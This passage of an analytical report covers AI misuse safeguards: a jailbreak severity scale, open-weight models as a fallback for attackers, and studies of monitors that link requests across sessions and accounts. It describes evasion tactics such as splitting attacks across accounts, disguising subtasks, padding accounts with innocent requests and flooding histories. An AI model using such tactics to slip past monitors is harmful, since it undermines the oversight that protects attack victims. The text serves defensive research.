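Users also give up some privacy, because Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it can study and respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic admits that this requirement has hurt it with customers.

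Anthropic narrowed part of the margin in September by letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. As a result, less than three months after the suspension, the public could do much of the work in the Amazon report with a stronger model and no bypass. This fits Anthropic's view that the work was never very dangerous.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale and asked for criticism. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores.

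| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| **Breadth** | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many |
| **Ease of weaponisation** | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
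| **Discoverability** | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The grader adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

The grader may then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that the company can't fix soon, a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others, and a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. This rule prevents a company from lowering an embarrassing result at the end, but the company can still choose low scores at the start, and a zero for capability gain overrides everything else.

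Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have given an attacker a new capability and received a severe rating. The same jailbreak today would provide zero capability gain, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

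By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be CJS-0. It was simple to use, but if Anthropic's tests are right, much weaker models could do everything it demonstrated. Anthropic drafted the scale after a dispute in which it had made this same argument, so outsiders have reason to want someone else to do the scoring, though the principle may still be sound. Resilient Cyber makes a similar point about software makers that rate vulnerabilities in their own products, and suggests moving the scoring to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project for AI.

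Anthropic's baseline counts other publicly deployed tools, including AI models that other companies may be monitoring too. Suppose Anthropic dismisses a jailbreak because GPT-5.5 can do the same task, and OpenAI dismisses one because Claude can. Each company then uses the other's leniency to justify its own, although an attacker could have used neither model for the task if both companies had blocked it. Counting only tools that nobody can monitor or withdraw would avoid this problem.

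The scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS worked well as a common language but badly as a guide to what to fix first, because it ignores whether attackers are using a flaw and what they could reach with it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for fixing flaws with a method that considers these factors. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot and a jailbreak of an agent with access to a power company's systems could get the same CJS score, though the second is far more dangerous.

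Before the suspension ended, CNAS proposed a different set of four axes for the government to use: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks measures how dangerous the released content is, and resembles capability gain. Diffusion measures how many people can get or reproduce the technique. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's scale, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that lasts through a long autonomous attack. This distinction would have been useful for Fable 5, since the UK institute had more success with single answers than with long attacks.

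CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. Responses would range from a patch to cutting off public access. Under this process, the government itself would have run the comparison with weaker models before deciding whether to act.

A severity scale could support the same kind of if-then commitment as a capability threshold, with a set response for each level of jailbreak. Anthropic has done this only in part. When it redeployed Fable 5, it promised to start deploying fixes immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A commitment for CJS-2 or CJS-3 would matter more often, because a company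 would respond quickly to an attack on the power grid even without a policy.

### Attackers who can use other models

Monitoring works only while the company runs the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its learned parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The developer then can't read the requests, block the answers or ban the user.

Kimi K2.7, a model of this kind from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reproduced the results in the Amazon report. For those tasks, a block on Fable 5 would have done little more to a competent attacker than force a switch to another model. It inconvenienced honest programmers about as much, and there are many more of them than attackers.

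The case for blocking is stronger where open-weight models still lag behind, because the block delays attackers until an open-weight model catches up. An ability that first appeared with Mythos Preview in April 2026 would be freely available around October 2026 if the lag is six months, or around April 2027 if it is a year. The delay is most useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws they find.

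The lag also varies by task. Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known vulnerabilities but far worse at writing exploits for Firefox. If an open-weight model matched Opus 4.8, blocking the first task would be nearly pointless, but blocking the second would still be very useful. Anthropic could test each strong new open-weight model on the tasks it blocks, and stop blocking those that the new model does equally well. The same policy follows from the Log4Shell example, since a jailbreak that unlocks such a task no longer gives attackers anything new.

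Some attackers will stay with a monitored model even when an alternative exists, because it is more convenient or they already have a stolen account. A company that stops blocking a task can still log it and investigate suspicious patterns. If it blocks the task, the attacker may move to an open-weight model, where the company can no longer see what they are doing or warn their victims. For tasks that open-weight models do equally well, offline monitoring may therefore protect more people than real-time blocking, and it doesn't interrupt honest users.

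## Experiments on attacks spread over many sessions and accounts

A monitor that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attacker who splits a harmful project across many sessions or accounts, as GTG-1002 did in 2025. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested monitors that combine evidence from many exchanges. Both monitors caught more attacks than one that checked each exchange alone, but they also flagged a few percent of harmless activity.

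### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that one user in 100,000 is malicious, and that a malicious user is twice as likely as a harmless one to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the sender is malicious is only about 2 in 100,000, which is too low to justify a ban.

Now suppose the same user sends 20 of these requests. If the requests are independent and each is $L$ times as likely to come from a malicious user, then after $n$ requests

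$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times L^n$$

The odds that the user is malicious start at 1 to 99,999 and double 20 times, which multiplies them by 1,048,576. They end at about 10.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%.

If the attacker sends the same 20 requests from 20 accounts that the company can't link, the chance for each account stays near 2 in 100,000. Linking the accounts only partly helps little. If the company could sort them into four groups of five, the chance for each group would be about 32 in 100,000.

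Real requests are rarely independent. A student on a security course may also send 20 suspicious requests in a row, because one exercise leads to the next. If those 20 requests carried only as much information as five independent ones, the chance would again be about 32 in 100,000. An attacker can also lower this estimate by sending innocent requests from the same account. In this model, a request that malicious users are half as likely to send as other users cancels out one suspicious request.

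### Actions are harder to judge than questions

Each exchange gives especially weak evidence when the model operates a computer instead of answering questions. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, had AI agents attempt 52 harmful tasks, such as stealing credentials or disabling a firewall, in an isolated test environment. They also gave the agents 52 ordinary harmful prompts, such as a request for fake news. The four language models that served as monitors typically caught 65% to 85% of the computer tasks, and all four did better on the ordinary prompts.

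The researchers think this is because an answer to a harmful question is complete in itself, while an agent takes many small steps, each of which could be part of an innocent task. For example, copying a folder of photographs could be part of a backup or a theft.

The monitors usually did better when they could read the agent's reasoning. But in that condition they also saw the user's instruction, which could state the harmful purpose openly. Attackers who hide their purpose should be harder to catch. Anthropic's method of analysing summaries of interactions together also improved detection, by up to 13%.

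The monitors were Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4o, all from 2024 or 2025, and newer models would probably catch more. The researchers measured only the share of harmful tasks that each monitor caught, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

### An attack that hides its purpose from the monitored model

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) first built an attack to test their monitor. A supervising model, gpt-oss-120b, divides a hacking task into pieces and gives them to new instances of GPT-5.2 as if they were ordinary engineering work. Because gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model that an attacker could run privately, the monitor has access only to the pieces sent to GPT-5.2, not to the overall plan.

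The experiment used hard exercises from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. On ten of these, gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself and about 37% when GPT-5.2 helped with disguised pieces of the work. It solved 40% when it didn't disguise the pieces, so hiding their purpose lowered its success rate only slightly.

GLM-5, a stronger supervisor, got no such advantage from the attack. It solved 90% of the exercises both alone and when it gave disguised pieces to GPT-5.2. An attacker who can already run a model that good gains nothing from GPT-5.2 on tasks of this difficulty, however well its developer monitors it.

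At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks that were split up within a single conversation, but only about 20% of distributed attacks, which were spread over separate conversations. On average, it caught the single-conversation attacks while they were still gaining access, but a distributed attack could carry out nearly the whole exploit before detection.

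### Linking requests by what they are about

Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor looks for related requests from different accounts and can block an answer in real time. It handles each request in four steps:

1. A language model scores the conversation from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers. Conversations with similar content get similar lists.
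3. The system compares this list with the average list of each existing cluster of conversations. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. If the request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. It then decides whether to allow the request.

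The clusters make this fast enough to use during an exchange. If each list has $d$ numbers, the work is proportional to $dN$ when comparing a new conversation with all $N$ earlier ones, and to $dM$ when comparing it with $M$ cluster averages. With a million stored conversations in 1,000 clusters, using the averages takes a thousandth of the work.

The monitor doesn't need to know who owns an account, so it could link an attacker's new accounts with stolen ones. But it will also link strangers doing similar work. If 30 students tried the same hacking exercise, they would send related, suspicious requests from 30 accounts. The language model is instructed to treat repeated offensive steps across sessions as strong evidence of misuse.

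For the main test, the researchers mixed distributed attacks into harmless conversations from public collections of coding and web tasks. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
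|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The standard monitor did much better here than its earlier 20%, perhaps because it needed to block only one request in a campaign. The stateful monitor's advantage is therefore smaller than the earlier result suggests. It caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100 at the same false positive rate, or blocked about half as many harmless conversations while catching the same number of campaigns. Even so, a false positive rate of 4.30% would interrupt 43,000 of every million harmless conversations.

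The task gets harder as the share of harmless traffic grows. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor could catch about 87% of campaigns while blocking about 3% of harmless conversations. With 100 for each harmful one, it caught slightly fewer campaigns and blocked 4.30% of harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. They didn't test a ratio close to the 100,000 to one in the example above.

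### Delay, cost and realism

Brown and colleagues report that their stateful monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one. At one setting, the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4. However, these figures seem to be 99th percentiles, not typical delays, and they count missed campaigns at their full length. The stateful monitor missed 15% of campaigns at this setting and the standard one missed about 32%, so the 99th percentile probably falls among attacks that the monitors never caught. The improvement may come more from catching additional attacks than from catching attacks sooner.

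About 99% of requests took almost no longer than with the standard monitor, because the system rarely needed the language model that reads several conversations together. But the standard monitor already has a language model read every request. Switching to this design would add more to the costs of a company that screens its traffic with probes than to those of a company already using the standard monitor, because it would need an embedding for every conversation and some way to produce the suspicion scores.

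The simulated traffic differs from real traffic in ways that probably make the results look better. The harmless conversations were mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, so the false positive rates give little indication of how often the monitor would block security professionals. The monitor's policy also banned all capture-the-flag exploits, which many people attempt legitimately. All the attacks in the main test came from one automated system, whose way of describing tasks may have made the attacks unusually easy to cluster.

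That system had no feedback from the stateful monitor, so its attacks weren't adaptive. To find out what adaptive attackers could do, Brown and colleagues had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. These testers made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and the clusters, which real attackers could not.

The testers found that superficial changes to a task could spread its pieces across neighbouring clusters and delay a review, so the researchers had the monitor check a set of related clusters instead of only the closest one. The testers also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The final design removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious conversations.

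The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model with false context, and all 29 in which they split an attack into parts within one conversation. The paper gives no overall figure for the testers' distributed attacks, the kind the monitor was built to catch. The researchers concede that an attacker who works very hard to disguise an attack can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

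Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Testers reused variations of the same jailbreak under different user IDs, and the monitor flagged these attempts more often as they accumulated. A company could use this to recognise a banned attacker who returns with a new account. But in a real service, clusters of related requests would also include honest requests for code review and debugging, which might weaken the effect.

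### Linking sessions by user

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) consider an attacker who uses many sessions but only one account. They first tested how much splitting a project helps by having nine models work on two harmful projects, a phishing kit (a fake login page with an email that lures people to it) and an improvised incendiary device. A run succeeded if the combined output earned at least half the points on a checklist.

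The models succeeded in 18.7% of runs when they got the whole project in one prompt, 26% when they got it over several turns, and 37.4% when each piece went to a new session. They also refused less often when the pieces were in separate sessions. But results varied greatly by model. Splitting the project made little difference for two of the nine models, and GPT-5 mini produced a login page in 81.7% of the phishing runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced none. An attacker could give each piece to the model least likely to refuse it, but Isak and Dressman didn't test this.

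Their monitor, Magnet, keeps track of what a user has obtained instead of what the user claims to want. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. A language model then reads the answers from each session and marks which components they contain. If $v_j$ is the list of marks for session $j$, the user's total after $m$ sessions is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_m$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so the total includes a component if any session produced it. Magnet flags the user when the total covers a large enough share of the components for some attack.

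Suppose an attack needs four components. One session produces a login page, marked (1, 0, 0, 0), and a later one produces a deceptive email, marked (0, 1, 0, 0). The total is (1, 1, 0, 0), or two of the four components. Another login page wouldn't change it, and neither would 100 sessions about cooking. Padding the account with innocent work therefore helps an attacker less than in the earlier example, where innocent requests cancelled out suspicious ones.

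The total can also never fall, which can cause false alarms for honest users. A web designer who builds login pages, writes password-reset emails and sets up websites for clients may eventually collect most of the components of a phishing kit. Magnet could reduce these false alarms by dropping components after a few months, but that would also help patient attackers.

### How well Magnet worked

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors. One judged each session by itself. The other used embeddings to select the 20 messages from a user's history that most resembled known attack components, and had a language model judge them together. The researchers published rates instead of counts, but the rates are exactly consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories.

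| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks caught out of 168 | False alarms out of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 75 | 3 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 126 | 6 |

If these counts are right, Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector that read 20 messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did far better than the detector that evaluated each session separately. In this test, linking a user's sessions mattered much more than how the detector combined them.

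Magnet would wrongly flag about 3.6% of innocent users, a rate counted per user instead of per conversation. Because malicious users are rare, most of the people it flagged in a real service would be innocent. A flag could therefore justify a closer look but not an automatic ban.

The researchers also tested attacks that flood the account with copies of the same harmful messages. With 25 copies, the 20-message detector caught 43% of attacks, down from 59%, because the copies crowded out other evidence. Magnet caught 66%, down from 73%. Copies can't remove components from Magnet's total, so the language model that reads the sessions must have missed some components, perhaps because the sessions had become longer. The results were erratic, though, as the 20-message detector caught 71% of attacks with 15 copies.

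Apart from this test, the attackers didn't adapt to the monitor. Isak and Dressman explicitly assume that attackers stay on one account, but Anthropic's investigators have found that real attackers often use more than one. The researchers suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or internet address, though these also link honest people, such as colleagues who share an office network.

The harmless histories came partly from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. These are more natural than simulated traffic but aren't typical of programmers or security teams who use AI agents all day. The researchers also appear to have counted failed attack attempts as harmless. That makes sense for a detector of accumulated components, but a company would want to find these attackers before they succeeded.

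Isak and Dressman say Magnet needs a moderate amount of computing, but they don't report how long it takes to detect an attack. A language model has to read the answers from every session, and Magnet can detect a component only after the monitored model has produced it. It also recognises only attacks that experts have broken down in advance. The test used kinds of projects that were already in its library, so the results don't show how it would handle a new kind of attack.

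Magnet loses track of an attacker who switches accounts. Brown and colleagues' monitor can follow the attacker across accounts, but only if the pieces of the attack resemble one another. A login page and a deceptive email have little text in common, so they might well end up in different clusters. A company could use both methods, but neither paper tests the combination.

Isak and Dressman also describe MOSAIC-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Steinberg and Gal in which someone plants a vulnerability through a series of innocent-looking programming tasks. Coding agents produced exploitable code in 53–86% of cases, and language models that reviewed the resulting changes approved about a quarter of them. A reviewer in that setting can inspect the finished code as a whole, but when an attacker assembles the pieces elsewhere, the AI company has to reconstruct the project from its own records.

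### What the company has to keep

Monitors differ in how much a company must store to link requests over time. Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps the suspicious conversations in each cluster. Magnet could in principle keep only a short list of components for each user and delete the text. This would be better for privacy, but the company couldn't check a flag against the original conversations or search old traffic for a kind of attack it learned about later.

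A short retention period helps attackers who work slowly. Suppose the attacker from the earlier example spreads the 20 requests evenly over 60 days, and the company deletes each record after 30 days. The company then never has more than ten of the requests at once. Ten requests raise the chance that the user is malicious to only about 1%, compared with 91% for all 20. The breach of Mexican government agencies lasted about seven weeks, so a 30-day record would never have covered all of it.

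The company could avoid this limit by keeping a running suspicion score after it deletes the text. But a customer who objects to stored conversations may also object to a permanent score, particularly if nobody can check how the company calculated it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many businesses have had zero-retention agreements, under which the AI company doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists an internal report, completed by 2 April 2026, on how changes to data retention could improve the company's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the 30-day retention requirement that the company introduced with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June covered prompts and answers on every platform that offered the models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the requirement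 overrode existing zero-retention agreements.

Anthropic explained its reasons again in its August Risk Report. A post on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes two. One is that hacking campaigns and efforts to develop biological weapons may consist of requests that each look harmless. The other is that an attacker may steal a customer's account or API key and use it against that customer. Anthropic said it had seen such attacks and had caught several of them only by examining many requests over time.

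The second reason is more persuasive to customers because it concerns their own safety. The blogger thinks it is also better grounded, and compares it to the ordinary practice of keeping security logs, since a system that examines events one at a time will miss campaigns. But the blogger also notes that Anthropic was asking customers to give up a privacy protection to improve its own detection, and suggests that heavily regulated customers might leave.

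Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the objections the company heard from customers. Some handle privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see this material. If Anthropic stores such data, a customer may have to notify all of its own clients and change their contracts. Many customers also wanted their own staff to review anything a monitor flagged.

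Anthropic had already put some protections in place. It says it records every access in a log that reviewers can't alter and normally deletes the data after 30 days. These measures make abuse less likely, but they don't help a law firm that isn't allowed to hand over the documents at all.

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that, after these objections and OpenAI's adoption of zero data retention, Anthropic backed away from the requirement for business customers when it launched its new models. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data and send any flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the data.

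This arrangement suits a company whose key has been stolen, because the victim gets the warning. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, since a front company set up to hack others would receive the flags about its own activity. Anthropic limits the program to eligible customers, who are still subject to its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems. Protection against malicious customers would depend largely on how well Anthropic checks eligibility and whether its enforcement team also learns about serious flags.

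Separate storage may also make it harder to link activity across customers. The attacker who stole an AI vendor's keys and then attacked about 30 AI companies could have left evidence in many companies' records. Anthropic says the most sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the automated systems can compare one customer's records with another's. If they can't, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would catch an attack spread over one company's accounts but could miss one spread over several companies.

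The default retention period was still thirty days in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this option, for example in response to misuse. While customers are using it, Anthropic can't search their past conversations for attacks that its real-time classifiers missed.

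The rule applies only to Anthropic's "Covered Models", which by then included every Fable and Mythos model from version 5 onward. Anthropic says it may designate a model when it crosses "capability thresholds that warrant additional safeguards", including in cybersecurity. The page doesn't define these thresholds, so customers who must give up some privacy to use a Covered Model can't check whether it has crossed one.
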